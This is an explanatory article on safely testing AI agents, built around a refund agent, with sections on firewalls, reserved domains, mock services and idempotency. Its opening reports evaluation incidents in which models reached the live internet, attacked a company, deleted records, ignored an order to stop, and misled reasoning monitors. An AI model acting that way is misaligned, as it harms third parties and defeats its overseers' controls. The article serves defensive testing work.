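Anthropic corrected its July account on 9 September. The first review had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That brought the total to seven runs. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic also reported in the September account that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at the company it attacked.

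Anthropic also changed its explanation from July, when it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September it attributed them partly to the models, which had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly to finish the task. It still believed that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

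Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an agent with an open connection will do damage. These models were told to break into a target, and most presumably found the simulated one where it was supposed to be. The refund agent has no such instructions, so an attack is much less likely. But it is told to send refunds, and a single unmapped call is enough to send a real refund.

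### How to make a miss harmless

In its August post, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. A developer who has set up only a redirection has the same problem. For a refund agent, most of the additional layers take little work to add.

A firewall outside the agent's container should block all outgoing connections by default, except those to the mocks and the model's API. The test still needs the redirection to work properly, but no longer relies on it for safety. If a refund tool ignores the proxy settings, for example, its call to Stripe fails. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use this arrangement for cyber evaluations, with the model's API as the only outside connection. The firewall has to be somewhere the agent can't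 change it, because an agent with administrator rights in its container could alter a rule there while trying to fix what looks like a network fault. Capable agents have sometimes got round network limits, so other layers of protection are still worth having.

**Keeping live credentials out of the test** limits what a missed call can do. A mock can accept any key, so the developer can give the refund tool a made-up one, which Stripe will reject if the request reaches it. A Stripe test key also works, since the worst outcome is then a simulated refund in the wrong place. The language model's key, however, has to be real. Anthropic advises keeping API keys outside the agent's environment, and one way to do this is to have an intermediary add the key to each request after it leaves the agent's container. Withholding live credentials protects only services that check them. The Philadelphia tip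 form didn't require any, and many contact forms don't either.

A test scenario usually contains made-up addresses, such as a customer's email or a supplier's website, and it is safer to take these from reserved domains. A plausible name ending in .com may belong to someone, now or later. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, reserved several names for such uses in a 1999 document called RFC 2606. They are the endings .test, .example, .invalid and .localhost, along with example.com, example.net and example.org.

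RFC 6761, from 2013, explains how software and registrars should treat reserved names. Registrars must not sell a name ending in .test, and public DNS servers should by default reply that it doesn't exist. A developer can therefore map `supplier.test` to a mock, and if the mapping fails, the call has no server to reach. Names ending in .invalid should never resolve, so they suit an address that has to fail. The name example.com, however, leads to a real, harmless web page. It is fine for a customer's email address in a document but a poor choice for a mock, since a missed call would get a reply.

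Reserved names such as `supplier.test` can't replace production hostnames such as `api.stripe.com`, because those are the hostnames being redirected. They may also hint to the agent that it's in a test. A model that can't reach `supplier.test` might try the same name with .com, which would bring back the problem that Irregular had. So whatever ending the developer chooses, it's worth checking that no real company has the fictional company's name. Package registries have no equivalent list of reserved names that a developer can rely on, so a test that installs software needs its own local registry.

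**Operators should check the route before each run.** Anthropic wrote in July that careful validation of every path to the internet would have exposed the problem sooner. Neither it nor Irregular had known that the connection was open. For the refund agent, a short script can call each mapped hostname from inside the container and check that the call appears in the mock's log. A successful reply doesn't show that the call reached the mock, because Stripe replies too. The script should use the same client library as the tool, since two programs on one machine can take different routes, as the .NET example showed. It should send a read-only request with a made-up key, in case the redirection is broken and the request reaches the live service. A random code in each request distinguishes the new log entry from those of earlier runs.

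The script should also test failures. It can call a hostname that has no mock and confirm that the call is blocked, then stop one of the mocks and confirm that calls to it produce an error. The second test would reveal calls to the backup DNS server and the backup email company, which few developers will think to list in advance.

Before a cyber evaluation, Anthropic also recommends having the model itself look for weaknesses in the environment, under close supervision and without internet access, and confirming that the task has a solution. Having the model look for weaknesses is probably excessive for a refund agent with fixed tools. Confirming that the task has a solution takes very little effort and removes one of the main reasons an agent would look outside the mock environment. A developer can do this by finding the order, issuing the refund and sending the email by hand, using the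 mocks.

When an agent makes an unmapped call, the firewall or proxy should record the blocked hostname, alert someone and end the run. Most alerts will be unimportant, such as a library checking for updates. The developer can add a mock or turn the feature off, which makes the next alert more likely to matter. Without alerts, blocked calls tend to look like poor performance by the agent. It's also sensible to check the live Stripe account's request log after a session, because it would show a call that had got past the other safeguards.

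The agent's statements can't mislead an alert based on network destinations, but they can mislead one that relies on a model reading the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic ran some new monitors that read reasoning over its incident transcripts, they missed the PyPI case because Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled them too. Anthropic's other new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught these behaviours reliably.

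Instructions in the prompt are also a safeguard, but one of the weaker ones. Anthropic recommends stating what is in and out of scope, and phrasing limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An order still applies if the model finds that it does have access, whereas a false description leaves the model to work out what else might be false. Neither wording would have helped in the evaluation where Haiku 4.5 was ordered to stop and submitted the form anyway.

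### What laboratories and governments changed

By the autumn of 2026, the main AI laboratories had stopped trusting their test configurations and removed live internet access from most tests. Anthropic had already cut access for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations, and in its October report it extended the cut to all internal evaluations. According to Search Engine Journal, the cut will last until the company confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch behaviour of this kind. In the meantime, Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. Its new blocking measures stopped every reported case in testing, but Anthropic already knew those cases, so the result is weaker evidence that the measures would stop new ones.

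OpenAI's post of 23 October, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes replacing the internet with a large store of saved web pages that its models can search and browse during training. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI calls this an "offline world" in which models can still learn to use applications. This is similar to redirecting the whole web to a mock, because a model that requests a page gets a stored copy and the site's owner never receives the request.

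Even with the offline store in place, one model found a way out through a network misconfiguration on 20 September. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models until 1 October while it strengthened the barriers, and it set teams of agents to look for weaknesses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept a few outside services connected after the Hugging Face incident for measurements, logging and authentication. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, which gave them limited forms of internet access.

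That finding is relevant to much smaller tests. Each firewall exception is a possible way out, even if it has nothing to do with the agent's task. A developer who has blocked everything except the model's API, an error-reporting service and a package registry has three connections to think about, and could probably do without the last two.

In a test in July, agents that had been deliberately given internet access acted against real people. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had made changes. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports three: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring while a test is running, and a reassessment of how it designs its evaluations and their environments. AISI describes the work so far as a first phase, which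 allowed it to resume most of its testing.

On 12 November the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity and intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, to use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The guidance is for organisations that test AI for cyber capabilities or for use in cyber defence, particularly where agents can run code or use credentials and networks. It doesn't cover the security of live production systems. Most of the advice would also suit testers outside its intended audience, such as a shop testing a refund agent.

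### Does isolation make the test less realistic?

The main objection to isolating an agent is that it is then not in the situation the test is supposed to represent. AISI had a good reason for giving its agents internet access, because real attackers have it and a model that can't download a tool may look less capable than it is. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in July and called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against the risk. Public benchmarks for web search also run on the live internet by default, so a laboratory that moves its tests offline may get scores that aren't comparable with anyone else's.

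In a post of 18 August, OpenAI wrote that higher security standards for its training and test environments had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Isolation takes far less work for a shop, perhaps a few days on a firewall and some scripts.

OpenAI considers live internet access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company will keep access off until better safeguards justify widening it, but it hasn't specified what those safeguards would be. OpenAI has an interest in saying that its tests lose little realism without the internet, and "most" allows for some evaluations that lose a lot. For those, Anthropic works out with the evaluators beforehand whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope. That condition seems reasonable, but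 it's demanding, given how long the Philadelphia tip went unnoticed.

The realism a test loses depends mainly on how much of the internet the agent would use. The refund agent needs Stripe, an order database and an email service. If all three have adequate mocks, blocking everything else removes nothing it would ordinarily use. An agent that books travel or researches suppliers could visit thousands of sites, and a store of saved pages will always lack some of them. A saved page can show a booking form, but somebody still has to build what happens after the agent submits it.

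A mock is often more realistic than the live internet for testing harmful or irreversible actions. A tester who uses a real government form has to tell the agent to stop before submitting it, an instruction no customer would give. On a mock, the agent can submit the form, read the confirmation and continue with its next step.

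## Ways to build the simulated service

A mock can produce replies in at least four ways. It can play back saved replies, return samples based on the provider's API description, compute a reply from records it keeps, or have a language model write one. The designs differ most when a reply depends on what the agent did earlier.

For example, the refund agent might look up a $120 charge, refund $40, and look up the charge again. Stripe's record of the charge includes `amount`, which is 12000 both times, and `amount_refunded`, which should go from 0 to 4000. Another field, `refunded`, stays false until the customer has got the whole $120 back. If `amount_refunded` is still 0 on the second lookup, the agent may reasonably conclude that the refund failed and send it again. The developer would then count a double refund caused by the mock.

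The table also covers a fourth $40 refund, which Stripe would refuse.

| Design | Refunded total on the second lookup | Reply to a fourth $40 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded replies | $40, if the agent repeats the recorded calls in the recorded order | An error from the playback tool, unless somebody recorded Stripe's |
| Stateless mock built from a specification | The same as before the refund | Success |
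| Stateful mock | $40, if its refund code is right | An error, if its refund code is right |
| Model-based simulator | Probably $40, but it can vary between runs | Probably an error, but it can vary between runs |
| Provider test mode | $40 | An error |

### Recorded replies

To make a recording, a developer sends the three calls to the real API once, ideally in test mode, and saves each request with its reply. A playback tool then answers matching requests from the file. Stripe suggests this for regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken existing behavior, and gives the Ruby library VCR as an example. mitmproxy has a similar feature for traffic from any program.

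By default, VCR matches a request by its method and address, and uses each saved reply once, in order. In the refund sequence, the first lookup therefore correctly returns 0 and the second returns 4000, although nothing has calculated a balance.

Replaying recorded responses works only if the agent repeats the recorded calls in the same order, and a language model may not. Suppose the agent looks up the charge twice before refunding it. The second lookup returns the reply recorded after the refund, which shows $40 already refunded. A careful agent would then stop, and the developer could easily mark that as a failure.

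Matching requests by method and address also ignores the amount, so an agent that requests a 40-cent refund gets the saved reply for a $40 refund. The developer can have the tool compare request bodies too, but then the 40-cent request has no match, and the agent gets an error where Stripe would have issued the refund.

Somebody also has to keep the recordings up to date. The tests for dj-stripe, a package that connects Stripe to the Django web framework, use both handwritten samples and samples captured from Stripe. According to dj-stripe's *Test Fixtures*, a handwritten sample can be short and suit one test, but updating it by hand is painstaking. A captured sample automatically includes any changes Stripe has made to its data format, but it may also include an API key or a customer's details, which the developer should remove before sharing the file.

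For testing an agent, playback is probably best kept for calls whose answers don't change during a run, such as fetching the shop's returns policy.

### Stateless mocks built from a specification

Many providers publish an OpenAPI specification, a file that lists an API's addresses, the parameters each one accepts and the format of each reply. A program can turn this file into a mock without anyone writing code for each address. One example is stripe-mock, which checks a request's address and parameters against the specification, then returns a fixture, a fixed sample object that Stripe generates from its own API.

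In the refund sequence, the agent asks for the $120 charge and gets the sample charge, whose amount is unrelated to the order. A good agent might stop at this point, but if it continues, the refund succeeds. Stripe's documentation is inconsistent about whether the mock copies valid values, such as the amount, into the reply or ignores them after checking them. Either way, the second lookup returns the same sample charge as the first, because the mock stores nothing.

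The Stripe mock can't produce a particular error on request. It returns success instead, so the agent could refund the same charge repeatedly without getting an error. The mock supports only the latest version of Stripe's API, which is a problem for a shop whose code expects an older format.

Stripe uses stripe-mock in the test suites of its own client libraries to check that each library contacts the right address with the right parameters. The shop could use it to check its refund tool in the same way. stripe-mock would reject a misnamed parameter, or text where the API expects a number, but it would accept 40 in place of 4000 because both are whole numbers. It needs almost no upkeep, since Stripe maintains the specification.

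When Stripe released the mock in 2017, it planned to make the replies realistic, but it has since dropped that plan. It tells developers to test every change in test mode because a mock might differ from the real API in "nuanced (and potentially dangerous) ways". This warning deserves some weight because Stripe knows its API better than anyone else who might write a mock of it.

### Stateful mocks

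A stateful mock keeps a record of each charge and updates it when a refund request arrives. The code for a refund has to do roughly this:

```
charge    = the charge that belongs to this payment_intent
remaining = charge.amount - charge.amount_refunded
if the request has no amount:  amount = remaining
if amount > remaining:         return an error
charge.amount_refunded = charge.amount_refunded + amount
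save the refund and return it
```

With these rules, the second lookup returns 4000 no matter how many times the agent looked up the charge beforehand. A fourth refund fails because `remaining` is 0, which matches Stripe's rule.

A mock that omits one of the live service's rules can produce a false test result. For example, Stripe accepts an idempotency key, a code the client attaches to a request so that sending it twice has only one effect. If the mock ignores the key, a harmless retry becomes a second refund, and the developer blames the agent. Stripe also takes refunds out of the shop's available balance, and a card refund stays pending if the balance is too low. A mock with no balance would return success every time, so the developer wouldn't learn whether the agent tells customers that a pending refund has gone through.

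Vercel, a web-hosting company, makes *emulate*, a set of stateful mocks for 16 services that includes the Stripe API Emulator. By default, each mock keeps its records in memory rather than in a database, in collections that the code can search and filter. The developer can save the records to a file to keep them after a restart. According to skills.sh, the mocks accept connections only from their own machine by default, so an agent in a separate container can't reach them unless the developer changes a setting.

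Going by its documentation, emulate can't run the refund sequence. A developer can create a payment, confirm it and look up the resulting charge, but neither Vercel's guide to the Stripe mock nor *@emulators/stripe*, the description of the package that contains it, lists an endpoint for refunds. The developer would have to write one, using code much like that above. Vercel advertises "production-fidelity" emulation, which may be a fair description of the checkout pages its examples concentrate on. Because a ready-made mock can lack endpoints the agent needs, it's worth checking its endpoint list against the agent's tools before choosing it.

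A mock can have many endpoints and still lack a feature that a particular agent needs. The Slack mock in emulate has dozens of endpoints, far more than Amplifier's 11, but it doesn't implement Socket Mode, the WebSocket method that Amplifier's bot uses to receive messages, so that bot couldn't run on it. Unless the developer sets `strict_scopes` to true, the mock also doesn't check whether a token has permission for a given action, so an agent could post in a channel where Slack would have refused it.

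Other stateful mocks of Stripe include *localstripe* and Enaia's *PaperTiger*, which is for Elixir applications. *PaperTiger*'s test suite runs against both the mock and the real Stripe. If Stripe changes its behaviour, a test that passes on the mock will fail on the real service. This is probably the best way to keep a stateful mock accurate, although it covers only behaviour that somebody wrote a test for. StrongDM used a similar idea when it compared its clones with the original services.

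Stateful mocks take the most work to write. Amplifier's Slack mock averages about 75 lines of code per endpoint. That is manageable for a refund agent that uses perhaps ten endpoints, but not for an agent with hundreds of tools.

### Model-based simulators

A language model can write replies for tools that would take too long to code by hand. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 914 tools across 30 services this way, including 23 for Stripe and 125 for the project-tracking service Jira. Coding them by hand at 75 lines each would have taken about 68,000 lines.

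The model needs enough information to answer as the service would. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, give a template for the prompt. For the $40 refund, its inputs would look something like this:

```
Tool schema:     create_refund(payment_intent: text, amount: whole number of cents)
Arguments:       payment_intent = [ID of the $120 payment], amount = 4000
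Scenario state:  charge of 12000, amount_refunded 0
History:         the conversation so far; the first lookup and its reply
Failures:        none
```

Under the template, the model has to check the arguments against the schema and the state, then reply in the tool's format. If the call changes something, the model also returns an updated state. If the call is invalid, the model returns an error that the agent can recover from. The model must not reveal any hidden notes about the scenario.

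The second lookup returns 4000 only if the model updated the state correctly after the refund and then read it correctly. It might instead add 40 to `amount_refunded`, or set `refunded` to true because a refund took place, although $80 of the charge remains. The prompt also contains the agent's own words, so if the agent claims it has already refunded the customer, the model could write that claim into the simulated records.

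Laskar and colleagues at Dialpad, which sells software for business calls and customer support, took 281 tools from the company's production catalogue and had a language model answer in place of the live services. The agents found and called the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and tools, just as they would in production. They tested 17 models on 500 scenarios. The best model, GPT-5.4, passed 45% of the scenarios, averaged across five language models that acted as judges.

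The main results include scores for the agents and a comparison of the judges, but no scores for the mocks' replies, so some of the failures may have begun with a faulty reply. The researchers chose scenarios in which another model, GPT-5.5, had produced a successful conversation, which suggests that most are solvable. They acknowledge that a language model can miss subtle errors in a workflow, both when it generates material and when it judges.

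Jung and colleagues instead looked for ordinary requests that lead an agent to do harm by combining several services. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write every tool's reply, based on the scenario's starting state and the history of calls to that service. Tools for the same service shared data, so a refund made with one Stripe tool should show up in another. The researchers ran 250 scenarios on each of four agents, and 192 of the 1,000 runs ended in harm that two judge models confirmed.

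The judges based their decisions partly on replies and states that Opus 4.8 had written. If the simulated address book returned the wrong email address for a client, the agent's next message could count as a leak, even though the agent had done nothing wrong. The researchers read all 192 harmful runs and found no sign that their method was exploiting the judges, but that doesn't show whether the simulated services behaved like the real ones. Opus 4.8 was also one of the four agents tested, and had the lowest rate of harm at 7.6%. It may be more careful, but reading replies written by a copy of itself may also have affected its rate.

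*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model-based simulator gets its replies wrong. The simulator works in two stages. In the first, ordinary code checks the tool's name, the required parameters and their types, and then a language model checks rules that a type can't express, such as whether an end date comes after the start date or whether a flight still has seats. If the call breaks a rule, the simulator returns an error for the first fault it finds. In the second stage, the model answers valid calls. It works out the answer from the stored state if the call concerns something in it, and otherwise makes up a plausible one.

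The researchers checked by hand 200 of the simulator's replies to calls that were malformed, broke a rule, or asked for something that wasn't in the stored state. The simulator was right 94% of the time. It was right 98% of the time on another 498 calls whose correct answers were in the state. They also compared it with ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools run on ordinary code, and the results matched on 151 of 161 calls. Most of the mismatches were minor, such as checking a user's login before the parameters instead of after them.

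A small error rate per reply adds up over a run. If each reply is right 94% of the time and errors are independent, all three replies in the refund sequence will be right 83% of the time. X-AgentRed's runs averaged 23.2 tool calls, and at the same error rate only about a quarter of runs that long would be error-free. These estimates are rough at best, because the two studies used different simulators and Castellani and colleagues deliberately made many of their test calls difficult.

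Their figures also appear to cover single calls against a fixed state, so they don't show how often a later lookup would reflect a refund. In one of their sample tasks, the agent processes the return of two items and refunds $649.48 through Stripe. The state they show before and after the task contains only the warehouse's stock, which goes from 0 to 2. If the agent then looked up the payment, the model would have to work out the balance from the history.

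To catch bad replies, Castellani and colleagues use a second language model as a judge. It receives the tool's description, the call and the reply, and returns a verdict with its reasons. They used it to discard tools that the simulator couldn't answer for reliably, which cut their collection from 85,447 tools to 73,883. The judge was correct in 680 of 698 test cases (97%). They report a false-positive rate of 0%, which seems to mean that the judge never approved a faulty reply, since they describe nine of its 18 mistakes as excessive strictness. A developer can also run the judge during a test and have the simulator generate a new reply when one fails. But a judge that receives only one call at a time may miss a balance that contradicts an earlier reply.

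Castellani and colleagues built their simulator mainly to train agents. After training on simulated runs, the largest of their three small models improved from 43% to 54% on a benchmark that they describe as using real APIs, so the simulated replies were realistic enough for the model to learn from. They consider hand-built environments and real APIs well suited to evaluation, because its results have to be repeatable. A model-based simulator can answer the same call differently from one run to the next. Laskar and colleagues' system saves replies for reuse, which should reduce this variation.

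For the refund agent, a sensible compromise is to track the balance in code and have a language model write only the parts that have no single right answer, such as the customer's messages.

### Provider test modes

A provider's test mode works like a stateful mock but runs on the provider's servers. In Stripe's test mode, the second lookup returns 4000 and the fourth refund fails because Stripe's own code does the calculation. That code also handles idempotency keys, so the developer doesn't have to. Stripe supplies test cards for some awkward cases, including one whose refund seems to succeed but later fails.

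Its main disadvantages come from being remote and shared. Enaia cites network delays, rate limits and unpredictable test data as reasons to build a local mock instead. An agent needs repeated runs, which make these problems worse. If 50 runs share one test account, an agent that lists recent refunds also sees refunds from the other 49 runs, and together the runs may exceed Stripe's rate limit. Each run also needs a new $120 charge.

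Test mode also requires a firewall exception. Stripe's test and live requests go to the same hostname and differ only in the API key, so the exception also allows live refund requests through.

A safer way to use Stripe's test mode is to check the mock against it. The developer can send the three calls and the extra refunds to both from outside the agent's container and compare the replies, so the agent never needs a connection to Stripe.

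### Controls that a local mock adds

A developer who runs the mock can choose its data before the agent starts. In emulate, this seed data goes in a short file. The Stripe example contains customers, products, prices and a webhook address, but no charges, so the developer would create and confirm a payment of 12000 before each run. Records in the file can have fixed IDs, so the shop's order database can refer to the same customer in every run.

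The developer can also force errors, a technique called fault injection. One mock, *stripe stateful mock*, lets the developer do this through the token that represents the customer's card. A token that begins `tok_500|tok_500|tok_visa` makes the first two attempts to charge the card fail with a server error and the third succeed. A random string at the end of the token keeps simultaneous tests from interfering with each other.

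If the mock returns an error before saving a refund, the agent can safely try again. If it saves the refund and then returns an error, a second attempt without an idempotency key issues another refund, bringing the total to $80. The agent gets the same error message in both cases, so the safe response is to look up the charge before retrying. An error after the refund is saved is hard to produce in a provider's test mode, and it tests one of the more likely ways for a refund agent to lose money.

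A delay can have the same effect. If the mock takes longer to reply than the client will wait, the agent sees a failure even though the refund went through. Some events, such as a bank rejecting a refund, take days. PaperTiger lets the developer control the clock for subscriptions and trial periods, and a refund mock could do the same to deliver the rejection within seconds.

Between runs, the `reset()` command in *emulate* empties the mock's records and reloads the seed data. The developer also has to reset anything else the agent can write to, including the order database and any notes the agent keeps. A leftover note that the customer has already received $40 would change the next run.

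The mock should log every action the agent attempts, including those the mock rejects. If the mock rejects a fourth $40 refund on a $120 order, the final records look the same as after three, and only the log shows that the agent tried to refund $160. For Slack, Twilio (messaging) and Linear (project tracking), emulate has an inspector page where the developer can browse the stored records and see which webhooks the mock has sent.

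The agent shouldn't be able to use these controls. The Twilio mock has an extra address that returns the latest verification code for a phone number, and it accepts the same credentials as ordinary Twilio requests. An agent that writes its own commands could fetch the code there instead of asking the customer for it, and so pass an identity check it would fail on the live service. The developer can prevent this by having the proxy forward only requests to addresses that exist on the real API.

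## How closely the mock must match the real service

How closely a mock must match the real service depends on what the developer is testing. No mock matches Stripe in every respect, and few tests need one that does. To check whether the refund tool sends a well-formed request, a developer can use stripe-mock, because a poor reply can't change the result. To check whether the agent recovers safely when Stripe doesn't reply, the developer needs a mock that saves the right records before the failure, returns them correctly afterwards, and handles a repeated request as Stripe would. An error in any of these can lead the developer to overestimate or underestimate how careful the agent is.

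A difference between the mock and the real service matters if it could change what the agent does next or how the developer judges the agent. The value of `amount_refunded` often affects both, but the exact format of a refund's ID hardly ever affects either.

| Question | What the mock has to get right | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool send a valid request? | Names and types of parameters | Most of the reply |
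| Does the agent refund the right customer the right amount? | Stored orders and charges, including some the agent could confuse | Rate limits, delays |
| Does the agent cope when the service refuses a call? | Which calls the agent's key allows, and the error for the rest | Delays, later events |
| Does the agent recover from a failure without paying twice? | What took effect before the failure, lookups, repeated requests, delays | Receipts, product details |
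| Does the agent tell the customer the truth about a pending refund? | The refund's status and the events that change it | Rate limits |

### Where a mock can differ

Extra fields in a mock's reply are harder to notice than missing ones, which usually make the code crash. Suppose the real reply to a refund request describes only the refund, while the mock's reply also includes the updated charge. The agent gets the new balance from the mock without asking for it, but on the live service it would have to look up the charge, and nobody has tested whether it does.

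Stored records have to agree between services as well as within each one. If the mock of Stripe records a refund but the shop's order database still lists the order as unrefunded, an agent that checks the database has good reason to refund the customer again. In the real shop, a webhook from Stripe might update the database, so the developer has to simulate the webhook too.

A mock can use a made-up key, but it should give that key only the permissions of the key the agent will use after release. A shop can give its agent a restricted Stripe key, and according to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, the API returns a 403 error if the key doesn't have permission for a request. A mock that accepts every key is simpler to write and safer to use, but it wouldn't return that error, so the developer might release an agent whose first refund fails.

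The mock should return several kinds of error, because different errors call for different responses. A 400 error usually means the agent should correct its request, and a 429 error means it should slow down. Elestio's *Self-Host Microcks*, a guide from a company that sells hosting for a mock server, describes how an agent can confuse two kinds of error. An API returns one 502 error, the agent retries, and the retries exceed the rate limit. The agent treats the resulting 429 as another temporary fault and retries again. The mock can produce this loop only if it counts requests or the developer can make it return a 429 at the right moment.

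Timing affects what an agent believes about its own actions. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) lists four ways a tool's reply can mislead an agent. One is delayed visibility, in which a change has happened but a lookup straight afterwards still returns the old record. An agent might email a customer, get a timeout, find nothing in the Sent folder because the folder is slow to update, and email the customer again. If the mock updates instantly, the agent never faces that situation.

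Events sent after the first response matter most when that response is lost. Stripe tells developers to prepare for webhooks about objects they have never received in an API response. If the mock drops the response to a refund request, it should still send the webhook, because on the live service the webhook might be the first sign that the refund went through.

Finally, the mock's data has to make mistakes possible. In a shop with one customer and one order, the agent can't refund the wrong person. A better test has two customers with the same surname, or one customer with two $120 orders, only one of which arrived damaged. Li and colleagues built the ClawsBench tasks this way, mixing the records the agent needed with irrelevant ones.

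### A refund whose reply never arrives

Suppose the agent requests the $40 refund, the service issues it, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The tool reports a timeout, which doesn't reveal whether the customer has the money. If the agent sends the request again and the service processes it as a new refund, the customer gets $80.

A client can prevent this by generating one idempotency key for each intended operation and sending it with every attempt. The server saves the result of the first attempt and returns it when the same key arrives again, as Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes.

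The table follows the $120 charge through both attempts, assuming that the developer makes each mock drop the first reply.

| Step | Stateless mock | Stateful mock, no key | Stateful mock, same key twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | Saves nothing | Saves a $40 refund | Saves a $40 refund and the key |
| First reply | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Second request | Success | Success, with a second $40 refund | Success, with a copy of the first refund |
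| Refunded total on lookup | Same as before the refund | $80 | $40 |

In all three columns, the agent ends with a success message and tells the customer that $40 is on its way. The stateless mock logs two requests but no balance that could reveal the mistake. The stateful mock's records show the extra $40 directly.

An idempotency key doesn't always prevent a duplicate refund. Stripe's client libraries can create keys and retry failed requests automatically, but this protects only the retries within one library call. An agent usually retries by calling the tool again, which runs the tool's code from the start. The library then makes a new key, and Stripe issues a second refund. For this situation, Stripe advises creating the key once, saving it, and supplying it with every attempt. A mock that logs the keys would show the fault, since the two requests would have different ones.

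The shop could also calculate the key from the request. Mansoor and colleagues do this by combining the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and a block of time. But if two $40 items in one order arrived broken, the second refund might get the same key as the first, and the customer would lose $40. And if a retry fell into the next block of time, it would get a new key, and the shop would pay the customer twice. A key based on the ID of the broken item would avoid both problems.

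A mock also has to copy Stripe's rules for idempotency keys. Stripe keeps a key for at least 24 hours, after which a request with the old key can start a new refund. If the agent reuses a key with a different amount, Stripe returns an error. If Stripe returns a 500 error, which means the outcome is unknown, it saves that reply and returns it each time the agent repeats the request with the same key. A mock that fails twice and then succeeds for the same key therefore lets the agent recover by retrying, which Stripe would not. On the live service, the agent would keep getting the same error and might try a new key, which could refund the customer twice.

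Other services may have different rules. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a standard header for idempotency keys, but it is a draft, and the October 2025 version had an expiry date of April 2026. Until services agree on a standard, the developer has to check each service's rules.

### How often agents make this mistake

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on faults of this kind. Its benchmark, LIMBO, has six stateful mock services, including billing, email and software deployment. LIMBO inserts a fault into one of the agent's requests, then counts the effects recorded in the mocks. Across 25,930 runs, the results depended heavily on the kind of fault.

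When a request had taken effect but the reply was missing, the strongest models looked up the record before retrying, so they sent a duplicate request in only 0.5% of runs. Weaker models sent one in 18%. All the models had an instruction to perform each action exactly once, and when Li removed it, the weaker models sent duplicates noticeably more often.

Looking up the record doesn't help if the first request hasn't taken effect yet. In one of LIMBO's faults, a request times out but takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. The agent looks up the record after the timeout, finds nothing and tries again, and then both requests take effect. The strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of these runs, and in 74% of runs where the network delivered a single request twice.

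Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests. If a service has no keys and an agent always finishes the task within time *T* when its first request never arrived, the agent will duplicate any request that stays in flight for longer than *T* + *λ*, where *λ* is the time records take to show a change. Until then, the agent observes exactly what it would if the request had disappeared. If the service guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can wait that long and then check. But few services document one, and in a version of the test where delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour per run still gave worse results than using keys.

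When Li let agents attach a key to any operation that changes something, they used it in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In each remaining duplicate, the agent had either sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried. These figures describe what happens after a fault and don't measure how often real services drop a reply, which is probably rare.

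To reproduce these faults, a mock must be able both to save a change before returning an error and to carry out a request after the client has given up on it. The developer should then judge the agent by the mock's records, because in 90% of the LIMBO runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

LIMBO's billing mock shows how a small simplification can hide a mistake. It treats refunds as naturally idempotent, meaning that repeating one has no further effect. This works for a full refund, since nothing is left to refund the second time, but not for a partial one. If an agent repeated a $40 refund on a $120 charge, Stripe would issue it again, and a developer whose mock copied LIMBO's rule would not see that the total refunded had reached $80.

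### Checking five office mocks against real accounts

Li and colleagues were unusually thorough in checking the mocks in ClawsBench, which imitate Gmail, Slack, and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive. They sent requests to real accounts and saved 169 of them, each with its reply. They then compared the mocks' replies with the saved ones at every level of nesting, looking at which fields were present, the type of each value, and the changes each request caused. They turned the comparisons into 328 automated tests.

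In the comparison, the team found 11 recurring classes of bug, and fixed them all before testing any agents. Eight involve the structure of a reply. The most common was returning the whole object after a change when the real service returns only part of it, so an agent can get a balance it never asked for. Others included returning an empty value where the real service omits the field, and representing an empty list incorrectly. The remaining three involve content: missing records that every real account has, wrong side effects, and fixed values in fields that the real service calculates. For example, a Stripe mock with this last bug would still return an `amount_refunded` of 0 after a refund.

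The team also recorded 65 quirks, or surprising behaviours, of the real services. A developer working from documentation alone would probably miss many of them. Comparing replies is better at finding errors of shape than errors of behaviour, so the high proportion of shape bugs may partly reflect the method.

The mocks are still incomplete. The Slack mock covers 45 of the 83 methods that the team counted in the real API, and none of the five mocks has rate limits, realistic delays or other users active at the same time. The Calendar mock includes two fields that the real service sometimes omits. The team left them in because none of the scoring programs uses them, so they can't directly cause scoring errors, but an agent might still read them and act on them.

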